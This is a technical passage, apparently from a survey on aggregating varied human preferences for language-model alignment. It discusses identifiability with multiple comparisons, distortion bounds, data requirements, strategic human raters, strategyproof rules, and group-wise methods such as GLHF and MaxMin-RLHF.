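average weights = (1/c) × average of P(q) q, where c ≈ 1/√(2πd)

and P(q) is the share of raters who prefer the response that q favors. The division by c magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 features it multiplies the error by about 79, and this simple estimator needs roughly 160,000 raters to bring the typical error in the average weights down to 0.1.

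### Two comparisons from the same rater

Average weights don't show how unequally a response treats people. Ge and colleagues consider developers who want to score a response by its average welfare minus a penalty for how much utilities vary across people. They prove that one comparison per rater isn't enough to identify that variation.

Suppose half the raters in one population want formal answers and half want informal ones, while in another population half want long answers and half want short ones. Raters in both populations split evenly on every pair of answers, but asking each rater a second question distinguishes the populations. The developer asks each rater to choose between a long formal answer and a short informal one, then between a short formal answer and a long informal one.

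| Population | Picks both formal | Picks both informal | Picks both long | Picks both short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided over tone | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Divided over length | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| No preferences | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A developer who knows that people disagree about tone can choose a neutral tone, which gives everyone similar utility. If they disagree about length, a medium length does the same.

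Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater identify the whole distribution of weights in the population, not only its spread. One comparison per rater shows only how the population differs from its mirror image, in which every rater has the opposite weights. The properties that the two share, such as the spread, can be recovered from the product of two answers from the same rater. This adds little work for raters, and the developer only has to record which answers came from the same person. However, estimating the spread by the same averaging method takes much more data, because it means dividing by c twice, which multiplies sampling error by about 6,300 when there are 1,000 features.

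Outside this model, two comparisons per rater can show that raters are divided without showing which side has more at stake. In the earlier population, 42 percent of raters value a special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.35. At β = 5, every pair ties. If each rater compares the special response with two others, it wins both times for 42 percent of raters and loses both times for another 42 percent, which shows that there are two camps. These percentages stay the same if the utilities are swapped, so that 42 percent value the others at 1 and the rest value the special response at 0.35. But the special response then has half the welfare of the others instead of twice as much. A third comparison tells the two populations apart, because the special response wins all three for 41 percent of raters in the first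 and 36 percent in the second.

### Choosing the best of three

A rater can also reveal more in a single answer if she picks her favorite of three responses. Suppose half the raters want a formal tone and half an informal one, and the developer adds a neutral version. Each rater's utility u is 3 for her preferred tone, 0 for neutral and −3 for the opposite tone, and she picks each response with probability proportional to e^u. In pairwise comparisons, each response still wins half the time. But when raters see all three together, they pick the neutral version only 5 percent of the time, while raters with no preferences would pick it a third of the time.

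Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues to show that, with unlimited raters, having each rater choose one of three responses is enough to identify the full distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that utilities are linear in known features, that responses vary enough in all of those features, and that the responses a rater sees are unrelated to her preferences. It also assumes that the distribution doesn't have too many extreme weights.

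Asking each rater to pick one of three responses also distinguishes the two populations that two comparisons could not tell apart. At β = 5, raters who see the special response with two others pick it 45.7 percent of the time in the first population and 43.4 percent in the second. The gap is small, so the developer would need several thousand answers to be fairly sure which population the raters came from.

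Chidambaram and colleagues claim more broadly that no finite number of pairwise comparisons per rater is enough, and that the number has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model. They prove impossibility only for one comparison per rater. Working out each individual's weights does require a number that grows with the parameters, but this is harder than finding the mix of weights in the population. Ge and colleagues find the mix with just two comparisons per rater, though only by fixing the strength of every rater's preferences.

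*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) similarly finds that single comparisons can't identify whether raters who like one response also tend to like another. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can identify this correlation, and the paper provides an efficient estimator with finite-sample guarantees.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested best-of-three questions on simulated raters, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater gave one answer about phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The training method alternated between estimating each rater's personality and training a separate policy for each personality. The table shows the accuracy of the best policy for each personality.

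| Type | Trained on pairs | Trained on best of three | Types known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (30% of raters) | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Its opposite (30%) | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Third (40%) | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Asking raters to pick the best of three helped with the two opposed types, as the theory predicts, but the policies were still far less accurate than those trained with known types. A choice among three also carries more information than a choice between two, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from solving the identification problem.

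A rater must read three responses instead of two, which matters when responses are long. Developers who already collect rankings can get best-of-three answers and linked comparisons from them without asking raters for anything more. This is another reason not to split rankings into anonymous pairs, besides the better lottery guarantee under distance costs.

### Stated strength and response times

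The developer could instead ask raters directly whether their preference is strong. In Ge and colleagues' model, a rater says yes if the difference in utility between the two responses exceeds a threshold τ. For almost every value of τ between 0 and 1, one such question per rater is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. This works only if all raters use the same threshold and the developer can control both the size and direction of the difference between the two responses.

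Many data sets already record how strongly raters prefer one response to another, though developers often reduce these answers to binary labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cites HelpSteer2-Preference as an exception. That project studied reward-model losses that use the stated strength, either by shifting the target reward gap or by giving strong preferences more weight.

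Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, work out how much it can help to ask raters how strong their preferences are, when a response's distance from a rater measures how bad it is for her. Each rater ranks all the responses and marks some places in the ranking where she strongly prefers a response to the next one. A strong preference means the higher response is at most α times as far from her as the next one, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

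The marks help in the two-rater example that showed why a single choice can't guarantee less than 3. One rater was exactly at her favorite response, and the other was almost halfway between the two responses. With α = 1/2, only the first rater marks her preference as strong, so the developer can tell which response to pick. If both raters mark their preferences as strong, one could be at her favorite while the other is only twice as close to her own favorite as to the other response. The wrong response's total distance from the raters is then twice that of the right one.

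The guarantee depends on whether marking is compulsory. If raters may leave a strong preference unmarked, no rule for a single response can guarantee less than 3, because perhaps nobody marks anything. If they must mark every strong preference, an unmarked step is informative too, and the guarantee can fall below 3. For m responses, it can't fall below

1 + 2 max(α, (1 − α^k)/(1 + α^k)), where k is m/2 rounded down.

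At α = 1/2 this limit is 2 for two responses, 2.2 for four and 2.88 for ten, so compulsory marks improve the worst-case guarantee only a little when the list is long. Abbaszadeh and colleagues argue that distortion will be lower than the worst case with real raters, because people usually have a few clear favorites. Their rule has a distortion well below 3 when every rater's first strong step comes near the top of her ranking. They also show that, with ten responses and α = 1/2, ignoring available marks can multiply distortion by at least 2.8, even when marking is voluntary.

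Response times might indicate strength of preference without extra work for raters. Halpern and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and co-authors on this approach. If people answer faster when they have a strong preference, quick answers on an evenly split pair suggest opposed camps, while slow answers suggest indifference. But people also take longer over long texts and hard questions. A rater may need ten minutes to find a bug that makes a program useless to her, and her slow answer would look like indifference. Comparing each rater's times with her usual speed on similar tasks would remove some of this error but would require many answers from her.

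### A few direct questions about utility

A developer can also collect rankings and ask each rater for the exact utility of one or two responses. In the example of 55 programmers and 45 beginners, asking everyone for the utilities of A and B is enough to find the best response in both cases, because everyone prefers B to C.

Even one question per rater reduces the worst-case loss substantially. Suppose each rater states the utility of her favorite response, and the developer picks the response whose supporters' stated utilities have the highest total. No response can have higher welfare than the average of all the stated utilities. With m responses, the winner's supporters account for at least 1/m of the total stated utility, so the distortion is at most m. Without such questions, the best possible distortion when choosing a single response grows on the order of m², and even that requires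 each rater's utilities to sum to one. The bound of m doesn't need this assumption because the raters state their utilities directly.

Asking each rater more questions lowers the loss further. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that, with m responses, Amanatidis and colleagues achieved a distortion of order √m using about log m questions per rater, and a constant distortion using about (log m)². Shah reports that Ebadian and Shah later achieved a distortion of order m^(1/q) with any fixed number q of questions per rater, provided there are at least as many raters as responses. For 100 responses, ignoring constants, the distortion is 100 with one question, 10 with two and 4.6 with three.

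### Ranking only the top few

A *top-t ballot* saves effort by asking each rater to rank only her t favorite responses. When each rater's utilities sum to one, first choices alone are enough for a single-response rule to achieve the best order of growth in welfare loss, so using short ballots adds little loss by that measure.

Short lists can lead to much larger losses when a rater's cost is their distance from the chosen response. Suppose each of 100 responses appears in the top ten of exactly 10 percent of raters. Whichever response the developer picks, the other 99 may all be at one point with 90 percent of the raters, while the 10 percent who listed the chosen response are halfway between it and that point. The chosen response then has 19 times the cost of any other. With m responses and lists of length t, the same arrangement gives a factor of 2m/t − 1, which falls to 3 only when raters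 rank half the responses. Random dictatorship avoids this problem by choosing a random rater's first choice, which keeps the expected cost within 3 times the minimum.

### How many bits each rater must send

Mandal and colleagues studied how much information any method needs from each rater. Shah summarizes their results from 2019 and 2020, which assume that each rater's utilities sum to one. To reach distortion d with m responses, each rater must send about m/d bits if her message is a fixed function of her utilities, or about m/d³ bits if the method can use randomness, for instance by asking different raters about different responses.

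With m = 100 and d = 5, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 100/5 = 20 bits for a fixed message and 100/125 = 0.8 bits for a randomized one. A complete ranking of 100 responses takes about 525 bits, yet no rule that picks a single response from such rankings can guarantee a distortion below 2,450. The rankings record the order of the responses but not how far apart they are.

The figure of 0.8 bits ignores factors that could raise it to several bits, and a rater's message has to depend on her utilities, not only on their order, so one comparison per rater may not be enough. Even a short message can take a lot of effort to produce. Twenty bits can name about three of the 100 responses, but a rater may have to assess all 100 before she knows what to send.

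### Private scales

One objection to asking raters how strong their preferences are is that people answer inconsistently and use different scales. In case one, the programmers prefer A to B by only 0.1, and the beginners prefer B to A by 1. If everyone calls a difference above 0.5 strong, only the beginners report a strong preference, and the developer can see that B is probably better. But if the programmers call any difference above 0.05 strong, all 100 raters report strong preferences, and the developer can only go by the 55 to 45 vote for A.

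The objection to asking raters for numerical scores has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Abbaszadeh and colleagues say precise numerical scores are often impractical to collect, and Ge and colleagues say reporting utilities is cognitively challenging, but both assume this rather than show it. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed even on simple comparisons, which suggests that their numerical scores would also have varied, but doesn't indicate by how much. Ge and colleagues think choosing between "strong" and "weak" is often easier than giving a number. That may well be true, but it doesn't give raters a common threshold for what counts as "strong".

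Raters who make two comparisons or choose the best of three responses don't have to say how strong their preferences are. This avoids the problem that people use words and numbers differently, but it still requires a common scale, which comes from the model of raters' preferences. Ge and colleagues give every rater the same total strength of preference, so someone who hardly cares about any response counts as much as someone whose work depends on the answer. Chidambaram and colleagues let strength vary but infer it from consistency, so a careful rater with mild preferences can look like a careless rater with strong ones.

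These assumptions do little harm when the aim is to find out what divides raters, and linked comparisons or best-of-three choices seem clearly worth the small extra effort for that purpose. These comparisons and choices are a weaker basis for deciding whose preference should prevail. A developer who needs to know whether beginners can use bare code would probably learn more by asking them than by inferring it from their choices.

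## Errors from few, unrepresentative or strategic raters

The limits on welfare loss for noisy raters assume that the developer knows the users' true win rates. In practice, win rates come from a limited number of raters, who may differ from the users and may not answer honestly. We can extend the proof of NLHF's guarantee to see how much such errors cost. If every estimated win rate is within ε of the true one, the NLHF policy N wins at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with the best permitted policy π*, instead of at least half. The linear bound on win rates then gives

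W(N) ≥ W(π*)/K − 4ε/β,

where K is the distortion limit with perfect data (2.53 at β = 5). At β = 5, an error of 5 percentage points costs at most 0.04, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. If the best policy has welfare 0.5, the guaranteed welfare falls from 0.197 to 0.157. If the best policy has welfare below 0.1, nothing is left of the guarantee.

### How many comparisons are enough

Gölz and colleagues work out how this error shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose n raters each answer q comparisons among m responses, and μ_min is the probability of drawing the rarest response for comparison. The expected welfare of NLHF is then at least

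W(π*)/K − O( (1/β)√(log(mn) / (n · min(1, q·μ_min²))) + log(mn) / (nβ·μ_min²) ),

where O hides a constant factor. The square of μ_min appears because raters see a pair of rare responses only when both draws happen to be rare.

If the developer draws all m responses equally often, μ_min is 1/m, and the number of raters needed grows slightly faster than m². Suppose each rater answers one comparison, and the developer wants a 95 percent chance that every win rate is within 5 percentage points of the truth. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,500 answers per pair are enough for 10 responses, which means about 75,000 raters. With 100 responses, there are 4,950 win rates to estimate accurately instead of 45, so each pair needs about 2,400 answers, and the total rises to about 12 million raters.

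Uneven sampling also increases the number of raters needed. If one of the 10 responses comes up only once in a thousand draws, the developer needs nearly 7 million raters to estimate its win rates equally well.

Borda scores need far less data, because each one averages over all of a response's opponents. For the same accuracy, about 7,000 raters are enough for 10 responses and about 84,000 for 100. Gölz and colleagues' bound for Borda is too loose to show this, because the proof adds up the errors of separate pairs. Needing less data is an advantage of RLHF, which ranks responses by Borda score, and it may outweigh NLHF's better guarantee when the list is long and the number of raters is limited.

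Asking each rater for more comparisons also helps, but only until q reaches about 1/μ_min². After that, the remaining error comes mainly from which people are in the sample. Even if OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT had been a random sample of users and had each compared every pair many times, a typical error in a win rate could still have been as large as 8 percentage points.

The 1/β in the bound reflects the extra data needed when raters are very noisy. At β = 0.1, limiting the loss from errors to 0.04 takes about 2,500 times as many raters as at β = 5.

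### The wrong raters, prompts or noise model

If replacing a share s of the raters would make the pool match the population of users, each win rate is off by at most s, so NLHF's guarantee falls by up to 4s/β.

Noisy answers give some protection against an unbalanced pool. In case one, where beginners can't use bare code, B (the code with a short explanation) is better than A (the bare code). At β = 5, A wins most comparisons only if programmers make up more than 80 percent of the raters. If raters always picked the response they preferred, a majority of programmers would be enough. A developer who knows each rater's group and the groups' shares among users can also reweight the answers, but reweighting can't represent a group with no raters.

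Error is harder to bound for prompts and responses that nobody has compared. If a response never appears in a comparison, μ_min is zero and the bound is uninformative. If a preference model predicts the missing comparisons, the inequality at the start of this section still applies as long as ε includes the prediction errors, but a developer can't measure those errors without collecting some of those comparisons.

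The noise model may also be wrong. If every rater answers at random a tenth of the time, all win rates move a tenth of the way towards one half. All margins shrink by the same factor, so the results of Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries do not change. Carelessness does more harm when it is concentrated in one group, because that group then loses influence, as also happens when β differs between raters. Gölz and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the noise model is unknown. A 73 percent win rate, for instance, corresponds to different gaps in utility under different models.

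Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the effect of a related mistake, assuming that utility is linear in a response's features. They used data on people's choices between kidney patients, between recipients of donated food, between outcomes in trolley problems (moral dilemmas about whom to save) and between language-model responses. For each person they fitted a linear utility and a quadratic one, which adds the square of each feature. They treated the quadratic utilities as true and calculated how much welfare a developer would lose by relying on the linear ones.

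| Data | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| Donated food | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.9% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.7% |
| Model responses | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 4.0% |

These losses are small, but the evidence is limited. The quadratic model clearly predicted choices better only for kidney patients, so it is a doubtful standard of truth in the other rows. For trolley problems, even the linear model's predicted probabilities scored worse than a constant guess of 50 percent on the usual logarithmic measure. Both models also assume the same logistic noise, so comparing them can't reveal an error in that assumption.

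A developer could repeat some comparisons and check whether people change their answers mainly when they find the two responses almost equally good, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In the kidney data, 23 percent of comparisons repeated one that the person had already seen, and people answered 6.9 percent of these repeats differently.

### Why raters might misreport

A rater who cares about the outcome can sometimes get a better one by lying. In the example of 55 programmers and 45 beginners, Borda picks B when everyone ranks honestly. If 36 of the programmers falsely rank the long tutorial C above B, B's score falls from 0.725 to 0.545, and A wins with 0.55. In case one, the lie raises each programmer's utility by 0.1 but reduces welfare from 0.945 to 0.55.

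Raters can also gain by exaggerating their preferences without reversing any of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF, a rater always benefits from answering as if her preferences were stronger than they are. Their proof assumes linear utilities, training questions that match those the model will be asked, and a model that chooses responses with the probabilities the fitted reward implies.

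In case one at β = 5, an honest programmer picks A over B 62 percent of the time. If every programmer always picks A, A's win rate rises from 35 to 55 percent, and the developer can no longer see that the programmers' preference is weak. The guarantees for noisy raters therefore depend on answers that raters have a reason to change. A rater who has been told to be consistent may also always pick A, without any dishonesty.

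A few strategic raters can do only limited harm to a method that uses only win rates. If they give at most a share s of the answers on any pair, each win rate moves by at most s, and the resulting welfare loss under NLHF is again at most 4s/β. At β = 5, one strategic rater among 100 equally active raters causes a loss of at most 0.008.

Methods that estimate each rater's utilities separately and then average them can be much more vulnerable to strategic raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and two features, which we can take to be code quality and explanation. One rater cares only about code quality and the other only about explanation. The first response scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on code quality and 0 on explanation. If both raters report honestly, the first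 response wins, with an average utility of 0.5 against 0.375. If the rater who cares about code claims to dislike explanation as much as she likes code quality, the second response wins, and her own utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under one published method of this kind, a single strategic rater can eliminate almost all the available welfare, however many honest raters there are. If the responses she likes have a feature that nobody cares about, she can do this by claiming to care about that feature intensely.

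### The price of making lies useless

A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that if raters may have any ranking and at least three responses can win, every strategyproof rule that returns a single response is a dictatorship, meaning that it always picks the favorite of one fixed rater. The theorem does not apply to rules that choose between two fixed responses, and a majority vote between two responses gives no rater a reason to misreport.

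Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to show that, with n raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible welfare. If one rater dictates the choice, that rater may slightly prefer a response that is useless to everyone else over one that everybody values highly. A rule that can choose only between two responses fails when both are nearly worthless. With 40 raters, the guarantee is at most 2.5 percent of the best possible welfare, and it shrinks as more raters are added.

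Choosing the dictator at random achieves this 1/n when utilities can't be negative. Each rater has a 1/n chance of getting her favorite response, which is worth at least as much to her as the one with the highest welfare.

### Taking the median

A strategyproof rule can do better if raters' preferences have a simple structure. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each rater likes a response less the further it is from her ideal length. The developer can then pick the median of the ideal lengths that raters report. A rater who wants something longer than the median gains nothing by naming an extreme length, because her true ideal is already above the median and exaggerating it doesn't move the median.

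Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this idea to responses with d features, in a method called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs* (maximum likelihood estimates).

1. Estimate each rater's feature weights from her own comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters. The margins of error make this a range of possible medians instead of a single set.
3. Choose the policy whose welfare is highest under the least favorable medians in that range.

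The method only works if the developer can adjust each feature independently. The best policy then sets each feature high or low according to the sign of its median weight, and a rater can't change that sign in her favor by exaggerating. The example with code quality and explanation doesn't meet this condition, because getting more of one means giving up some of the other.

Estimation errors still leave a small incentive to lie. If each rater answers q comparisons, her possible gain is of order √(d/q), multiplied by a number that is large when her comparisons reveal little about some features. Ignoring logarithms and a similar multiplier, the welfare loss is of order

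√(d/n) + n√(d/q).

The factor of n in the second term means the guarantee requires a very large number of comparisons from each rater. With 15 features, the first term falls to 0.1 at 1,500 raters, but for the second term to reach 0.1, each rater would have to answer more than 3 billion comparisons. The method may need far fewer in practice, because the best known lower bound on the loss is of order √(d/q), without the factor of n. Reaching 0.1 at that rate would still take about 1,500 comparisons per rater.

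The more serious weakness is the first term's assumption that the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows. This is reasonable if weights are spread evenly around their average, but not in case one, where 55 percent of raters give an explanation a weight of −0.1 and 45 percent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.395, in favor of the explanation, but the median is −0.1, and adding more raters in the same proportions won't change it. Exaggerated weights have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how strongly raters feel, but for the same reason it doesn't reflect when a minority has much more at stake.

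### Random dictatorship and a model's impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules are strategyproof when raters report how much weight they give each feature of a response. They describe a model by its *impact*. For each choice between two responses, they multiply the difference in features by how far the model's probability of choosing the first exceeds one half, then average over all the choices the model will face. A rater's welfare, relative to a coin flip, is the dot product of her weights and the impact. Recalculating the impact without one rater shows how much her participation helps or harms everyone else.

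In these terms, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it in effect always gives each rater her favorite from a set of possible impacts that her own report can't change. Random dictatorship meets this condition. A single model can reproduce the average effect of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by choosing each response as often as raters favor it. If 55 percent of raters favor A over B, the model would give A 55 percent of the time.

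Random dictatorship yields average welfare of 0.728 in both cases, about 23 percent below the best welfare in case one and 24 percent below it in case two. In case one, this is slightly worse than a coin flip, which averages 0.7475. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as a gain over a coin flip. Because this gain can be zero or negative, they find that the distortion of random dictatorship has no finite limit, despite the 1/n guarantee. The worst cases resemble case one, with a small group that feels strongly and a large majority that leans slightly the other way.

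The loss is also provably small when raters' weights lie close to the average. In the four data sets studied, random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the maximum welfare, and less where majorities were larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on what was desirable but differed in how much it mattered to them, while in the trolley and language-model data they often wanted opposite things.

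Ordinary RLHF approaches random dictatorship as raters become perfectly consistent, provided that all raters are equally likely to answer each question and the other assumptions of the exaggeration result hold. Raters then gain nothing by exaggerating, because none can appear more certain than she already does. However, their answers no longer contain any information about strength of preference, and if the developer then trains the model towards the highest reward, raters again have an incentive to lie about their rankings.

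The four data sets show roughly how much strategyproofness reduces welfare, but not how often raters lie, because the people in them had little to gain by lying. The same is probably true of paid contractors. Users who vote on a public leaderboard, or campaigners who want a model to take their side, have more reason to misreport. Unless many of them are likely to misreport together, limiting how many answers each person can give on any pair seems a better first defense than a strategyproof rule, because it limits the damage while keeping what honest answers show about strength of preference.

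## One response for everyone or one for each group, 2024–2026

The rules so far give every user the same response or the same lottery. Suppose half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Every shared lottery over the two responses then has an average utility of 1/2, even if the developer knows all the utilities exactly. Giving each half its favorite raises the average to 1.

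Giving everyone the same response causes the entire loss in that example, but much less of it in the example of 55 programmers and 45 beginners. If the model gives programmers bare code (A) and beginners code with a short explanation (B), everyone gets a utility of 1. The best shared response has welfare 0.945 in case one and 0.955 in case two, so sharing alone lowers welfare by about 0.05. Separate responses also remove the larger danger of mistaking one case for the other, because the developer needs to know only what each group likes best, not which group feels more strongly.

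### A guarantee for every group at once

Services with user accounts often have custom instructions, settings and a memory of past conversations, which can reveal the groups a user belongs to. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this information in a method called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). The developer lists the groups, which may overlap, before training.

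If nobody belonged to more than one group, the developer could run NLHF in each group. But a retired beginner who prefers short answers may belong to three groups, and the model can give her only one lottery. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group would avoid the conflict, but ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations, and many would have hardly any data.

GLHF instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. The lotteries all start at the reference policy, and the weights start equal. Each rater then answers a single comparison.

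1. GLHF mixes the lotteries of the rater's groups, with more influence for groups that have larger weights.
2. It draws one response from the mixture and another at random from the remaining responses, and the rater picks the one she prefers.
3. If the mixture gives the winner probability p and the loser probability q, the winner scores q/(p + q) and the loser scores −p/(p + q).
4. Each of the rater's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner and away from the loser, within the KL budget. A group gains weight if its lottery's average score was positive and loses weight if it was negative.

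The final policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds. Suppose a mixture draws A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent, and the rater picks B. B scores 0.6 and A scores −0.4, so the mixture's average score is zero, as it always is. A group whose lottery draws B 70 percent of the time has an average score of 0.3 and gains weight.

The zero average makes overlapping groups manageable. Apart from small corrections, any weight that one group gains must come from the rater's other groups. If a group's lottery outscored the mixture for long, its weight would exceed the total, which is impossible. The updates in step 4 also stop any fixed lottery from outscoring the group's own lottery for long. With enough data, the final policy therefore wins at least about half its comparisons within each group against that group's best permitted lottery. The linear bound on win rates then limits the distortion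 in every group to K, the best guarantee for a shared policy (2.53 at β = 5). Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee lower distortion in the worst case, which arises when group membership is unrelated to preferences.

### Data needs and agreement within a group

The remaining error in a group is the largest margin, wins minus losses, by which a permitted lottery can beat the policy there. With T raters, m responses and a share p of users in the group, this error is of order √((m − 1)/(Tp)), ignoring logarithms. For a group with a tenth of all users, the exact bound shows that about 2.3 million raters are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This assumes ten groups, four initially equally likely responses, and no KL limit. With a hundred groups, about 3.2 million raters would be enough, because the number of groups enters the bound only through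 a logarithm. Choosing pairs uniformly at random replaces m − 1 with m(m − 1)/2, which doubles the number of raters required for four responses and multiplies it by 50 for 100 responses.

The guarantee improves when the members of a group want similar things. Let W* be the welfare of the group's best permitted lottery, and let R be the amount by which average utility would exceed W* if every member received her own favorite. With unlimited data, the group's welfare is at least

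W* − (K − 1)R.

If all members share a favorite that the KL budget allows, R is zero and the distortion approaches 1. If 90 percent of a group value A at 1 and B at 0, and the rest have the opposite tastes, W* is 0.9 and R is 0.1. At β = 5, the group's welfare is then at least 0.747, whereas the general bound guarantees only 0.355. The proof applies the same linear bound as before to how far each response falls short of a member's favorite.

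A guarantee for several overlapping groups doesn't automatically extend to the whole population. Suppose three equally common types of user all value response A at 1 and response B at 0, and the policy gives A only to type 2. One group contains types 1 and 2, and another contains types 2 and 3. Each group gets half the available welfare, but the population gets only a third, because type 2 belongs to both groups. A developer can avoid this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

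### Two experiments with rated responses

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on a public survey in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities between 0 and 1, used 375 respondents to help choose the groups, and kept the other 3,369 for the test. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison, which followed their ratings unless the ratings tied. The researchers trained on nine tenths of the respondents and measured welfare from the ratings of the rest, across 100 random splits.

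In the second experiment, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas, which differed in age, education, technical background and preferred writing style. Two of the answers were wrong. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 simulated respondents.

Both experiments used a KL budget of 0.5, measured from a reference lottery that gave all responses equal probability. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over all runs.

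| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Reference lottery, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, training a shared policy made the worst-served group worse off than leaving all four coffees equally likely. The policy moved towards the coffees that most people liked, and people over 45, women and less experienced drinkers tended to have different tastes. With a larger KL budget, the worst-group distortion of NLHF increased, while that of GLHF fell. The average user gained little from separate lotteries, since the distortion for the whole population was 0.992 with GLHF and 1.005 with NLHF. (A value below 1 is possible because the benchmark is a single lottery for everyone.)

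All these losses are far below the worst-case bounds. With noisy simulated raters (β = 4), the theoretical limit was 2.07, while GLHF's worst-group distortion was 1.09 for coffee and 1.06 for the answers, and NLHF's was 1.27 and 1.32. In the main tests the simulated raters made no mistakes, so there was no finite limit. The theory's bound on error from limited data is also conservative, and after roughly 3,000 comparisons it is too large to be informative for the over-45s.

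But the low figures from the coffee test are weak evidence about harder choices. Even an untrained lottery lost only about a tenth of the available welfare, so no coffee was useless to many people the way bare code is useless to beginners. The ratios also depend on counting the lowest rating as zero utility. The second test had no human raters, and in both tests the researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the majority's. They compared GLHF only with methods that ignore groups, so the results show that membership information is useful but not that GLHF uses it better than other methods would.

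### Whether average welfare is the right aim

When groups have to share a policy, the one with the highest average value may leave a minority with nothing. If 90 percent of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10 percent value them the opposite way, that policy always chooses A. Different aims lead to very different lotteries between A and B.

| Aim | Chance of B | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Average |
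|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Probability in proportion to support | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Highest average, with at least 0.2 for each group | 20% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A separate response for each group | – | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim for the best result for the worst-off group, a principle they take from Amartya Sen's account of egalitarianism. Their method sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts her answers, refitting each model to its raters, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time improving the reward of the group whose reward is currently lowest. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, but does need enough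 answers from each rater to assign her to one.

They argue against a single reward model because it learns little about a small group. With equal numbers of two kinds of simulated rater, such a model predicted the second group's choices with 70 percent accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42 percent, worse than guessing. They also prove that a shared RLHF policy must fall short of a group's own ideal by an amount that grows as the group becomes smaller and its tastes more distinctive. But no shared policy can match the ideals of two opposed groups, so this theorem alone isn't a reason to prefer the max-min aim.

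On three data sets, the max-min model beat the original language model in 55 to 60 percent of comparisons judged by the smaller group's preferences, while the single-reward model trained on the most unbalanced data won 45 or 46 percent. The larger group was no worse off. When the single reward model learned from equal numbers of both groups, the max-min model's advantage for the formerly smaller group was only 2 to 8 points, which could easily be chance with 50 test prompts. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results, and the tests measured win rates rather than average utility. In a smaller test, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones. Protecting the minority required little sacrifice there because a short positive review satisfies both groups.

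Max-min also loses little average utility in the programmer example. The best lottery for the worst-off group gives everyone about 0.91 in both cases, which is 0.04 or 0.05 below the highest average. With directly opposed tastes, however, max-min gives each side half of what it wants, whether the minority is 10 percent of users or 0.1 percent. A utilitarian can object that with such a small minority, almost everyone gives up half their utility to benefit very few people.

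Utilitarians can also appeal to a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. As Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, it shows that if a society's choices follow the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then it must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. Max-min violates the axioms because, with two opposed groups, it ranks A and B equally but ranks a coin flip between them above both. Defenders of max-min can reply that the coin flip is better because it gives both groups a chance. Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, so a developer could count a vulnerable minority more heavily without violating it.

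Max-min is difficult to apply in practice because comparisons don't show which group is worst off. Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, yet adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would stop the training method from treating that group as the worst off. Averaging the groups' rewards avoids this problem because the extra 10 raises every response's average equally. Both approaches still need a common unit for the two groups' gains and losses.

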